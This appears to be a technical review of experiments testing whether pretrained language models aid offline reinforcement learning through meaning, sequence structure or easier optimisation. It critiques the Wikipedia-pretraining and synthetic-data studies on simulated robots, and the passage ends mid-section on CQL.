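# Whether pretrained language models help reinforcement learning through linguistic content or generic structure

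## The question and the experiments that can answer it

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward which actions to take. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Since about 2021, researchers have combined the two by further training language models to steer a simulated robot, do chores in a virtual house or play a text adventure. These agents often learn faster, or cope better with unfamiliar tasks, than agents that start from random weights (a network's adjustable numbers). Some of the benefit appears in tasks that involve no words. For example, pretraining on Wikipedia helps a simulated robot to walk.

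Pretraining on text may help an agent because of what the text means. It may also help because long training on almost any prediction task can make a network a better starting point than a random one, in which case the meaning of the text would not matter. The answer bears on the larger claim that agents built on language models adopt human concepts. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used models far smaller than those of 2026. In many of them, the agents learned from demonstrations or fixed recordings and did not act during training.

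### Policies, transformers and pretraining

At each step, an agent observes a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and a new state. The policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) explains that nobody tells the agent which action was correct. The agent must judge each action by the reward it can expect over the rest of the task, since one action may affect every later reward. The sum of the rewards is called the return, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

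Trial and error takes a lot of resources, and two common methods avoid it. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states, actions and rewards that another policy produced. Hu and colleagues mention healthcare and autonomous driving as fields where this is attractive. Imitation learning trains the policy to predict the actions in expert demonstrations.

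The transformer is the network design behind modern language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers, its embedding. Each layer then lets every position gather information from other positions, an operation called attention. From its own numbers each position computes a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each query with all the keys and takes an average of the values, weighted towards the positions whose keys match best:

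$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. A small feedforward network (often called an MLP) then processes each position separately. In models that generate text, a mask blocks attention to later positions, so each prediction depends only on the tokens before it.

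Pretraining is training on one body of data before the task of interest. For the language models in question it usually means next-token prediction. The probability of a text $x_1, \dots, x_N$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the earlier ones:

$$P(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to make real text more probable. Fine-tuning then continues training from those weights on the task of interest. To find out what pretraining contributed, experimenters fine-tune the same network in the same way from random weights and compare the results. In control tasks, they usually normalise scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Results vary from run to run, so they average over several seeds, or runs with different random numbers.

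### A trajectory written as a sequence

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, recast reinforcement learning so that it looks very much like next-token prediction. Suppose an agent must get from room A to room D, and every move earns −1 except the move into D, which earns 0. One recorded run goes from A to B, from B to C and from C to D, with rewards −1, −1 and 0. The Decision Transformer replaces each reward with the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end:

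| Step | Return-to-go | State | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | A | go to B |
| 2 | −1 | B | go to C |
| 3 | 0 | C | go to D |

The table becomes one sequence of nine elements when read row by row: −2, A, go to B, −1, B, go to C, 0, C, go to D. The transformer learns to predict each action from everything to its left. Suppose the recordings also contain a long detour from A with a return of −5. In training, the short route then follows −2 and A, while the detour follows −5 and A. To use the trained policy, the experimenter enters a high return and the starting state, here −2 and A. The network outputs an action, and the environment provides a new state and a reward of −1. Subtracting that reward from −2 gives the next return-to-go, −1, and the process repeats.

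For a simulated robot, the states are lists of measurements and the actions are lists of motor commands. In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) feed returns, states and actions into a pretrained language model through separate, newly trained linear projections, which convert the numbers into vectors of the size the transformer expects. The trajectory never passes through the model's vocabulary, so the policy mainly inherits the transformer layers.

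### Three explanations of a gain

One explanation is that the model helps through linguistic content, which is what it learned about the meanings of words and the world they describe. Text about kitchens associates milk with fridges, so an agent trying to fetch milk might open the fridge first. In *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues (2025) give this as the motive for combining language models with reinforcement learning, which typically lacks the broad world knowledge that these models can supply. This explanation is plausible for an agent fetching milk, but much less plausible for a robot whose inputs are joint angles.

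Another possibility is sequence structure. To predict text well, a network has to relate distant elements, such as a pronoun and a name or a closing bracket and its opening one, and predicting trajectories requires something similar. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Can Offline Reinforcement Learning Help Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that both tasks predict what comes next from the present and the past, with both short and long dependencies. Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, suggests that the similarity between text and trajectories is "more abstract and fundamental than linguistic information". On this view, the network keeps attention patterns from pretraining, such as which earlier positions to attend to, and could have learned them from any data where they help prediction.

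The remaining candidate is easier optimisation. Training changes the weights in small steps, and some starting weights allow faster or steadier progress than others, whatever data produced them. This idea is older than agents with pretrained language models. *Transfusion* (2019), on medical imaging, examined whether pretrained weights have "feature independent" benefits such as better scaling. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) cites several papers, on vision and on language, that attribute part of the benefit of pretraining to a good initialisation rather than to the transfer of "concepts". For agents, *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests that pretraining on unrelated data may make optimisation smoother during fine-tuning.

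Generic structure covers both sequence structure and easier optimisation, because neither depends on meaning, but the two lead to different predictions. If the gain comes from sequence structure, the pretraining data must contain elements that predict one another, and the gain should be largest on tasks where the agent has to use its history. If it comes from easier optimisation, it could appear with random pretraining data, and even in a plain feedforward network that receives one state at a time.

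All three could be at work in one agent, and their effects may not be additive. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, 2026) analyses a very simplified network in which the scale of the initial weights in each layer determines whether fine-tuning can reuse and refine the features from pretraining. If transformers behave even somewhat similarly, a change of scale could prevent fine-tuning from using helpful content without erasing any of it.

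### Interventions that can separate them

Each of the following is an ablation: the experimenter removes or replaces one thing and measures how much of the gain is left.

Renaming applies where the agent reads text. The experimenter applies a vocabulary permutation, a fixed random relabelling in which, for example, every "fridge" becomes "violin" and every "milk" becomes "Tuesday", throughout fine-tuning and testing. Because the relabelling is consistent, the agent loses no information, but it can no longer use whatever the model learned about fridges in pretraining. Scrambling is harsher because shuffling the order of the words, or giving an object a new name at each appearance, also destroys sequence structure. *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022) converts all of a policy's inputs into sequences and examines whether those sequences have to be natural strings.

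Renaming is an imperfect test of whether content matters. Given enough fine-tuning data, a network can learn what "violin" now stands for, so even if a gain came from content, the final score might not fall. The loss might appear only as slower learning or as worse performance on objects that were rare in the fine-tuning data. Attention patterns may also be tied to particular words, in which case renaming damages sequence structure along with content. This makes a drop after renaming weaker evidence for content, since lost structure could also have caused it.

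Replacing the weights tests what the network itself carries over. *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022) takes each weight matrix of a pretrained model, computes the mean and standard deviation of its entries, and fills a new matrix with random numbers that share those two statistics. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, shuffle the entries within each layer, which preserves every value and destroys the arrangement. They express the outcome as a fraction of the original gain:

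$$\frac{\text{score with altered weights} - \text{score from random start}}{\text{score with pretrained weights} - \text{score from random start}}$$

A value of 1 means that the alteration removed none of the benefit of pretraining, and 0 means that the network did no better than one trained from scratch. The experiments also transfer only the attention layers, or only the feedforward layers, to find which part is useful.

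If such a network keeps the whole gain, scale is enough to explain it. If it does not, pretraining may still help by making optimisation easier, through the arrangement of the weights or through statistics other than their mean and spread. *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* makes this reservation about its own test. Researchers can also test specific explanations one at a time. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) noticed that pretraining concentrates attention on a few positions, so they trained other networks with an explicit penalty that produces the same sharpness, to test whether sharpness alone could explain the gain.

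Freezing comes at the matter from the other side. The experimenter holds the pretrained layers fixed and trains only the parts around them. Layers that never change cannot owe their value to being easy to train, so a gain over equally frozen random layers points to computations that the pretrained layers already perform. (The argument is not airtight, because the surrounding parts still train through the frozen layers, and some layers may make that easier.)

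One kind of experiment changes the pretraining data but keeps the training procedure. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) pretrains on randomly shuffled Wikipedia text to separate the effect of the corpus's nature from that of mere "warm-up" of the network. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaces language with synthetic data. It uses data from a Markov chain, a random process in which each element depends only on the one before, with 100 possible states and random transition probabilities. It also uses IID data, in which every element is drawn independently, so there are no relations between positions for a network to learn.

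A well-matched control changes only the order of the tokens. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), a study outside reinforcement learning, shuffles the tokens within each synthetic pretraining sequence, which preserves vocabulary, sequence lengths and token frequencies.

An experimenter can break the link between language and situations by pairing unchanged text with the wrong situations. Suppose an agent receives an English description of each scene. The experimenter randomly reassigns the descriptions, so that the kitchen, for example, always comes with the sentence about the garden. The sentences are still fluent, and each scene still has its own. But two similar kitchens no longer get similar descriptions, and the agent would need that correspondence to benefit from the meaning of the text.

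The table sets out what each explanation would predict if it were the only cause of the gain.

| Intervention | Linguistic content | Sequence structure | Easier optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename words consistently | Gain shrinks | Gain mostly survives | Gain survives |
| Use random weights of the same scale | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Gain survives if scale is the cause |
| Freeze the pretrained layers | Gain can survive | Gain can survive | Gain shrinks |
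| Pretrain on structured sequences without meaning | Gain disappears | Gain survives | Gain survives |
| Pretrain on IID data | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Gain survives |
| Pair situations with the wrong descriptions | Gain disappears | Gain mostly survives | Gain survives |

No single row distinguishes all three explanations. Supporting sequence structure requires a combination of results, such as a gain that remains with meaningless but structured data and disappears with IID data.

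### Where the language model sits in the agent

Not every intervention fits every agent, because a language model can enter an agent in quite different ways.

A pretrained language model can supply the initial weights of the policy, as in the robot experiments. Fine-tuning may then change any of those weights, and the inputs may contain no words. In such cases, pretraining is more likely to help by making optimisation easier than by providing linguistic content.

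The language model can also work beside a separate policy, as a source of embeddings or goals. In *MIRA* (2026), the language model extracts features from the input and a policy module makes the decisions. The survey *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a use in exploration, where embeddings from a model of images and text determine which situations count as new, and the agent earns a bonus for reaching them. Schoepp and colleagues add planners that split a long task into sub-goals. In most of the planning and reward systems they tabulate, the language model does not change during training, so its weights cannot help by being easy to fine-tune. It could help by giving similar situations similar embeddings or by setting sensible goals, and both are closer to linguistic content. But a code that merely gave each situation a distinct label might also help a policy learn,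 and the natural way to test this is to use wrong descriptions.

Finally, the language model can be the actor, taking the observation as text and producing the action as text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the model as a function from prompt to answer, which can also serve as the environment or the reward function if the prompt changes. Schoepp and colleagues distinguish fine-tuned actors from frozen ones, which improve only through better prompts or stored experience. If a frozen actor does well on a new task, easier optimisation cannot be the reason, because its weights were not optimised for that task. Its actions are also words, so pretraining makes some of them more probable than others before any reward arrives. Such an actor could depend heavily on linguistic content even if a robot policy with the same initial weights did not use it.

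## Language pretraining for control tasks that contain no words

Reid and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained language models to control simulated robots, and compared them with a transformer that started from random weights. These tasks make a good test case because they contain no words. Pretraining on text helped, and they took this as a hint that language and trajectories share some structure. The gain is probably real, but it is small and uneven, and the experiments do not show where it comes from.

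### Three robots and nine datasets

The robots come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and HalfCheetah runs on a front leg and a back leg. All three earn reward mainly for moving forward. The recordings are nine datasets, three per robot, from D4RL, a public collection for offline reinforcement learning. The "medium" datasets contain runs by a partly trained policy. The "medium-replay" datasets contain the experience that such a policy gathered during training, including failures, and the "medium-expert" datasets mix medium runs with expert ones.

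D4RL fixes both ends of the scoring scale for each robot. On Hopper, a return of about −20 counts as 0 and a return of 3,234 counts as 100, so a return of 2,500 becomes

$$100 \times \frac{2500 - (-20)}{3234 - (-20)} \approx 77$$

A policy scores above 100 if it does better than the reference expert and below 0 if it does worse than the random policy.

### From Wikipedia to motor commands

The smaller of the two main language models, ChibiT, has the same design as the Decision Transformer, with three layers, one attention head and about 596,000 parameters. Reid and colleagues pretrained it for six hours on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million tokens. The larger model is the small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained on web text. It has 12 layers and, by Reid and colleagues' count, 84 million parameters, about 140 times as many as ChibiT.

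They fine-tuned both models as Decision Transformers for 100,000 updates, on stretches of 20 timesteps. The main loss is the squared error on the trajectory, and they added two more terms to it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\cos} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\cos} = -\sum_i \max_j \cos(I_i, E_j)$$

Here $I_i$ is the vector that the new input layers produce for one return, state or action, and $E_j$ is a word embedding. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so $\mathcal{L}_{\cos}$ turns each input towards the word embedding it already resembles most. Comparing every input with the whole vocabulary would be slow, so they grouped the word embeddings into clusters and used the cluster centres. Training did not converge when they used the average similarity instead of the maximum.

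At most, this loss term keeps the inputs within the range of vectors that the layers received during pretraining. It does not translate robot states into words. No part of the loss connects a bent knee with the word "knee", and the nearest cluster could contain unrelated words, such as the names of football clubs.

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss. It keeps the network predicting text while it learns trajectories, so that fine-tuning does not immediately overwrite what it learned in pretraining. Both added terms fade to zero within the first 5,000 updates, and removing either one has little effect. On the three medium datasets, ChibiT averages 67.7 with both terms, 67.1 without the similarity term and 67.4 without the language-modelling term.

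### The size of the gain

The table gives the normalised scores, averaged over three seeds. CLIP and ImageGPT are two further pretrained models that served as comparisons.

| Dataset | Decision Transformer | ChibiT | GPT-2 | CLIP text encoder | ImageGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 86.8 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.9 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 107.6 | 110.0 | 110.9 | 110.2 | 6.9 |
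| Walker2d, medium-expert | 108.1 | 108.4 | 108.9 | 108.5 | 0.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.6 | 43.3 | 42.8 | 42.3 | 1.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 67.6 | 82.1 | 79.1 | 66.9 | 5.7 |
| Walker2d, medium | 74.0 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 74.1 | 0.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 36.6 | 39.7 | 40.3 | 37.9 | 1.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 82.7 | 81.3 | 94.4 | 85.8 | 5.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 66.6 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 69.9 | 9.1 |
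| Average as published | 74.7 | 78.3 | 80.1 | 76.3 | 3.7 |

(The nine GPT-2 scores actually average 79.9, which is also closer to the increase of 5.1 points that the paper gives in its text.)

ChibiT scores 3.6 points higher than the Decision Transformer on average across nine datasets, but over 40% of that gain comes from Hopper medium. On the other eight, the gain averages about 2.3 points, and on Hopper medium-replay ChibiT does slightly worse than the Decision Transformer. Half of GPT-2's gain comes from Hopper medium and Hopper medium-replay. When Takagi repeated part of the experiment with a randomly initialised network of GPT-2's size as the baseline, only Hopper showed a clear gain. TD3+BC, an offline method with no transformer and no pretraining, averages 75.3 on the same nine datasets, slightly more than the Decision Transformer and 3.0 points less than ChibiT.

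The four Atari games are less informative. The agents learned from 1% of a large archive of recorded play, and scores are scaled so that a professional gamer gets 100. Both language models averaged higher than the Decision Transformer on every game, but mostly by less than the spread between seeds. On Breakout, ChibiT scored 280.3 and the Decision Transformer 267.5, but ChibiT's scores had a spread of 63.7. On Qbert, the language models scored about 22, compared with 15.4 for the Decision Transformer and 104.2 for CQL, an older offline method without a transformer.

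Reid and colleagues also claimed that language pretraining made models converge faster. They counted a model as converged once its score came within two points of its best, and timed each model on one graphics processor, using the medium-expert datasets.

| Model | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 3 h 14 min | 3 h 23 min | 2 h 47 min |
| ChibiT | 43 min | 48 min | 36 min |
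| GPT-2 | 1 h 27 min | 1 h 32 min | 1 h 2 min |

"Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?" claims in its abstract that pretraining makes training three to six times faster. The training times it reports give speedups of 4.2 to 4.6 times for ChibiT and 2.2 to 2.7 times for GPT-2. The GPT-2 speedup is below the claimed range but still remarkable, since the network is 140 times the size of the baseline.

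### Why images seemed to settle the matter

To test whether any long pretraining would help as much as language, Reid and colleagues included ImageGPT, a transformer of the same general type as GPT-2 that was trained to predict the next pixel in an image. By their count, the two models had the same number of parameters and roughly the same amount of pretraining data, about ten billion tokens each. The text model gained around five points, while the image model fell to 3.7, barely better than a random policy and worse than one on some seeds.

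They inferred that language modelling and trajectory modelling share something that image modelling lacks. They suggested this might be because language and trajectories are naturally sequential, whereas a two-dimensional image has to be forced into a line. In their conclusion they went further and saw a hint of "some underlying universal structure across sequence modeling domains". CLIP also seemed to fit this explanation. Its text encoder learned from text by matching captions to pictures instead of predicting the next word, and it gained only 1.6 points. They took this as a sign that learning to generate sequences transfers better than learning to tell them apart.

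In attention maps from Hopper medium, the early layers of both GPT-2 and the randomly initialised network attended to every third earlier position, so that actions attended to earlier actions and states to earlier states. ImageGPT mostly attended to recent positions. In the middle layers, GPT-2 began to attend more to earlier returns-to-go, while ImageGPT attended to a single state. In the last layer, GPT-2 attended heavily to the first returns-to-go in the sequence, while the other two networks spread their attention roughly evenly. The return-to-go specifies how good a run the policy should produce, so the researchers suggested that GPT-2 might make better use of the goal.

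ImageGPT's poor result is weak evidence that images lack the structure that text shares with trajectories. If that were the only problem, ImageGPT would be expected to score around 70, about the same as a network that starts from random weights, but it scored 3.7. Something about its weights stopped the network from learning at all. Takagi traces part of this optimisation failure to very large gradients combined with a limit on their size. ImageGPT also has twice as many layers as GPT-2, so the two networks differ in more than their data.

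The attention maps are also weak evidence. They come from networks after fine-tuning, on the dataset where ChibiT gained the most. The pattern in steps of three also appeared in the network without pretraining, presumably because every third element of a trajectory has the same type, which any network can learn from the recordings. GPT-2's preference for returns-to-go is more distinctive, but the maps do not show that this preference improved the policy's score or came from text.

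Even if the inference were right, it would concern sequence structure and not meaning. The sensor readings bypass the vocabulary, and a network of ChibiT's size can hardly have absorbed much about how legs work from six hours of Wikipedia. Nor is there any obvious way for it to discover that the fourth number in its input has to do with a leg. So however large the gain turned out to be, it could not show that understanding words helps an agent. (It could not show the opposite either. An agent that reads instructions might still profit from knowing what they mean.)

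### Frozen layers, positions, size and context

Four smaller experiments bear on what the network might be carrying over.

When Reid and colleagues froze ChibiT's attention and feedforward layers and trained only the projections for returns, states and actions, the scores on the medium datasets fell from 43.3 to 26.4 on HalfCheetah, from 77.8 to 63.3 on Walker2d and from 82.1 to 57.7 on Hopper. The frozen average of 49.1 is well below the 61.4 of a Decision Transformer trained from scratch. What the layers learned from Wikipedia was of limited use without fine-tuning, which fits the idea that pretraining mainly provides a good starting point. Without a comparison to a frozen network with random layers, we can't tell whether the frozen language layers helped at all. Tarasov (2022), in *Prompts and Pre-Trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turned robot states into readable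 text and still found fine-tuning crucial for robots, though it was not necessary in finance environments.

A second experiment replaced the pretrained position embeddings, the vectors that encode each element's place in the sequence, with random ones. The average score on the medium datasets dropped from 67.7 to 66.0. Reid and colleagues concluded that knowledge of position is important and transfers from text. Such transfer would be evidence that generic sequence structure helps, but most of the drop comes from Hopper, where the score fell by 3.7 points, less than ChibiT's spread of 4.6 between seeds.

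Pretraining on Wikipedia also changed the effect of model size. The experiment compared networks of about 600,000, 3 million, 18 million and 84 million parameters on the medium-expert datasets. Larger networks did worse when they started from random weights, probably because they overfitted the limited recordings, but better when they were pretrained, though with diminishing returns. This suggests that pretraining protects large networks from a problem, probably overfitting, that barely affects small ones. The results do not show whether this protection depends on the pretraining data being language.

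Longer context did not help either model, which counts against explanations based on long-range structure. Increasing the context from 20 to 60 timesteps changed ChibiT's average from 67.7 to 67.3 and the Decision Transformer's from 61.4 to 61.2. The robots' sensors report positions and velocities, so the current state already contains most of the information needed to choose a good action. If pretraining on text helped by teaching a model to relate distant elements, we would expect little benefit on these tasks.

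### How far to trust the numbers

The most important problem is when the reported score is taken. Reid and colleagues tested each policy for ten episodes every 5,000 updates, or 20 times during fine-tuning. They write only that they "perform early stopping". According to *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*, both they and Chen and colleagues reported the best test score.

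Taking the best of many noisy tests inflates the result. Suppose a policy's true score stays at 70 and its test scores vary around that with a standard deviation of 5. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of 20 tests will average about 79. The inflation is larger for policies whose scores fluctuate more. The practice also breaks the rules of the offline setting, because finding the best checkpoint requires running the robot.

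*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports both the best-checkpoint score and the average over the last four tests from a rerun with 20 seeds. On the nine datasets above, a Decision Transformer without pretraining averages 73.8 on the first measure and 59.5 on the second. On Hopper medium-replay alone, it scores 77.8 and 46.7. The choice of measure thus changes the baseline average by about 14 points, four times the gain reported for ChibiT. But the same measure applies to the pretrained model, so the choice does not by itself create a gain for pretraining. In the rerun, Wikipedia pretraining added about one point on these datasets at the best checkpoint and 2.5 over the last four tests, both less than the original 3.6.

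Two other common complaints are less serious. One is that the baseline scores in the main results come from Chen and colleagues' paper, but when Reid and colleagues ran the Decision Transformer themselves, it averaged 74.5, practically the same as the published 74.7. The other is that three seeds are few, especially on Hopper, where scores vary a lot. An appendix extends the robot experiments to ten seeds for ChibiT and the Decision Transformer, and ChibiT still scores higher, but there are no ten-seed results for GPT-2 or the Atari games.

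The claim about speed is weaker. The training times for ChibiT and GPT-2 come from one implementation, and those for the Decision Transformer come from another, its inventors' published code. ChibiT and the Decision Transformer are the same size, so a difference in hours could easily come from the software. Counting updates instead of hours avoids this problem. In the 20-seed rerun, the Decision Transformer needed 14,100 updates on average to reach 90% of its own final score, and the version with Wikipedia pretraining needed 13,200 to reach that same score. The added losses also made each update slower, so 100,000 updates took 3 hours 43 minutes instead of 2 hours 12 minutes. The rerun defined success differently from the original, but a fourfold speed-up seems hard to reconcile with these figures.

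### Later agents bring words back in

Researchers have built on the idea more than they have retested it. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduced LaMo, which freezes a pretrained language model and trains small added weight matrices (LoRA). According to *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), LaMo gains most when rewards are rare and recorded data is limited. Any good starting point would help most in those conditions, whether it contained linguistic content or only generic structure.

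In *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also train LoRA weights on a frozen language model, but their agent receives a written description of each task. The same language model encodes the description and forms the core of the policy, so part of any gain could come from what the description means.

*DecisionLLM* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes Qwen2.5 models to steer a ball through a maze. It feeds in the trajectory as vectors, much as work from 2022 did, but places them inside a written prompt that explains the goal, the actions and the reward. The model with 0.5 billion parameters scores 130.9, against 63.8 for the standard Decision Transformer and 109.9 for an extended version of it. The two higher scores each have a spread of around 50. The paper tests every 200 updates and reports the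 peak score, a practice that was already a problem in earlier experiments.

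## Pretraining on sequences that are not language

ImageGPT's failure on the robot tasks is weak evidence that text is special, because a network that can't learn at all reveals little about what data a good one needs. A cleaner test is to pretrain the same small transformer on meaningless sequences whose structure the experimenter controls. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* did this with the Decision Transformer, and random sequences improved performance on the robot tasks at least as much as Wikipedia did. This is strong evidence that linguistic content doesn't explain the benefit in small networks. More surprisingly, it is also evidence that sequence structure doesn't explain it, though results differ for larger networks and for tasks that need memory.

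### A random Markov chain in place of Wikipedia

The synthetic data comes from a Markov chain with 100 states, which take the place of words. For each state, the researchers draw 100 numbers from a uniform distribution and use softmax to turn them into the probabilities of the possible next states. They pick a starting state at random, draw the next one using the current state's probabilities, and continue until they have about as many tokens as WikiText-103. The probabilities stay fixed throughout and have nothing to do with robots.

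Here is the same procedure with three states:

| Current state | Random draws for A, B, C | Probability that A, B, C comes next |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.23, 0.46, 0.31 |
| B | 0.7, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.44, 0.24, 0.32 |
| C | 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.25, 0.34, 0.41 |

Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each draw and divides by the total for the row. For state A this gives 1.22, 2.46 and 1.65, which add up to 5.33, so the chance of moving from A to B is 2.46/5.33, or 0.46. Suppose the chain produces A, B, A, C, C, B. The transformer predicts each state from the ones before it, and the loss at each step is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave the next state. A network that has learned the table assigns probabilities of 0.46, 0.44, 0.31, 0.41 and 0.34 to the five steps, for an average loss of 0.95, compared with 1.10 for a network that treats all three states as equally likely.

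The real chain has even less structure than this example suggests. If the draws lie between 0 and 1, the range the researchers give for a later experiment, then with 100 states every next state has a probability between about 0.6% and 1.6%. Learning the entire table lowers the loss only from 4.61 to 4.56. Since the next state depends only on the present one, a network can predict it without attending to earlier positions. The IID version removes even this structure by making every state equally likely at every step, so the best prediction never changes.

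The network has the same design as ChibiT. The researchers pretrained it for 20,000 updates on synthetic data or 80,000 on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it for 100,000 updates as a Decision Transformer. They added Ant, a four-legged robot, to the three earlier robots, for a total of 12 datasets, and ran 20 seeds on each. The scores are averages over the last four tests of each run.

| Pretraining data | Medium-expert | Medium-replay | Medium | All 12 datasets |
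|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 53.6 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 88.6 | 56.0 | 65.1 | 69.9 |
| IID states | 88.1 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 71.3 |
| One-step Markov chain | 93.6 | 61.6 | 65.5 | 73.6 |

Pretraining of any kind makes almost no difference on the medium datasets. Much of the gain on the other datasets again comes from Hopper, whose medium-expert and medium-replay datasets account for nearly half of the total gain from Markov chain data and three quarters of the gain from IID data.

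### Which differences are real

The researchers print a deviation beside each average, such as 5.4 for the networks without pretraining. That number is the mean of the 12 deviations between seeds, so it greatly overstates the uncertainty in the average itself. If the seeds are independent, the standard error of an average over 12 datasets with 20 seeds each is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{12}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{\sigma_i^2}{20}}$$

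where $\sigma_i$ is the deviation between seeds on dataset $i$. Without pretraining, the squared deviations add up to 511, which gives a standard error of 0.42. The same calculation gives 0.44 for Wikipedia, 0.39 for IID data and 0.41 for the Markov chain. A difference between two of these averages then has a standard error of about 0.6.

The Markov chain's lead of 5.9 points over no pretraining is about ten standard errors, and IID data's lead of 3.6 is about six. Wikipedia's 2.2 points are also more than chance would easily produce. The chain beats IID data by about four standard errors. The gap between IID data and Wikipedia is 1.4 points, or 2.4 standard errors, so it is safer to say that IID data matches Wikipedia than that it beats it. (The paper makes both claims in different places.)

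These standard errors measure only the random variation between runs. In a later experiment with another algorithm, the researchers started every run from the same pretrained network. If they did the same here, all 20 runs share the strengths and weaknesses of one set of pretrained weights, and the standard errors understate the uncertainty in the chain's lead over IID data.

The choice of score also matters more for IID data than for the Markov chain. At the best checkpoint, networks average 82.0 without pretraining, 82.8 with Wikipedia pretraining, 82.5 with IID data and 84.7 with the Markov chain. The advantage of IID data shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.5, which is within the noise. IID pretraining apparently does little to improve the best policy a run finds, and mostly keeps the run from deteriorating afterwards. That would still be a useful benefit to optimisation, since an offline learner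 can't test its checkpoints on the robot to pick the best one.

Pretraining also means more training in total, so the researchers gave the networks without pretraining additional fine-tuning. Their average score rose from 67.2 to 69.1 with 20,000 extra updates and to 70.7 with 80,000. The 80,000 extra updates matched the total for networks pretrained on Wikipedia, which averaged slightly less, at 69.9. Networks pretrained on the Markov chain averaged 73.6 with fewer total updates than either. They also needed 9,600 updates to reach 90% of the baseline's final score, compared with 14,100 for the baseline.

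### Changing how much there is to learn

If the chain helps because the network learns its structure, then more structure should help more. The researchers varied four settings, one at a time, and these are the averages over all 12 datasets:

| Setting | Results |
|---|---|
| Earlier states that the next one depends on | 1: 73.6; 2: 73.0; 5: 71.8 |
| Number of states | 10: 71.9; 100: 73.6; 1,000: 74.0; 10,000: 72.9; 100,000: 72.4 |
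| Temperature | 0.01: 71.7; 0.1: 73.1; 1: 73.6; 10: 72.4; 100: 71.9 |
| Pretraining updates | 1,000: 70.5; 10,000: 71.2; 20,000: 73.6; 40,000: 74.4; 60,000: 74.2; 80,000: 73.8 |

Every version scores above 67.7, the score without pretraining, so it is very unlikely that one lucky set of weights produced the gain. But the size of the gain does not correspond to the amount of structure.

The clearest case is data in which each state depends on several earlier ones. When it depends on two, the network has to attend to the previous position as well as the current one, but this doesn't improve its performance. When it depends on five, there are ten billion possible combinations of earlier states and only about a hundred million tokens of data. If each combination has its own random probabilities, almost none appears often enough for the network to learn what follows. The data is then effectively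 noise to the network, but pretraining on it still adds 4.1 points.

The researchers divide the draws by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. In the small example, a temperature of 0.1 would make the chain move from A to B 98% of the time, while a temperature of 10 would give all three states a chance of about a third. With a 100-state chain, the two extreme temperatures produce nearly the same score. The score is 71.7 at 0.01, where the most likely next state follows more than half the time, and 71.9 at 100, where the chain is hard to tell from IID data.

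The length of pretraining has a clearer effect. A thousand updates are enough to reach 70.5, slightly above the result from 80,000 updates on Wikipedia, and the benefit levels off after about 40,000. Pretraining on two trivial tasks, repeating the current token and replacing it with a fixed partner, gave 70.0 and 70.4, also about the same as Wikipedia.

### The same gain without a sequence

A Decision Transformer could in principle use history, but Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the older offline method used as a comparison on Atari, works from one moment at a time. CQL trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It also lowers the estimates for actions missing from the recordings, because no data would correct an overestimate. The network is feedforward, with two hidden layers of 256 units and no attention layers.

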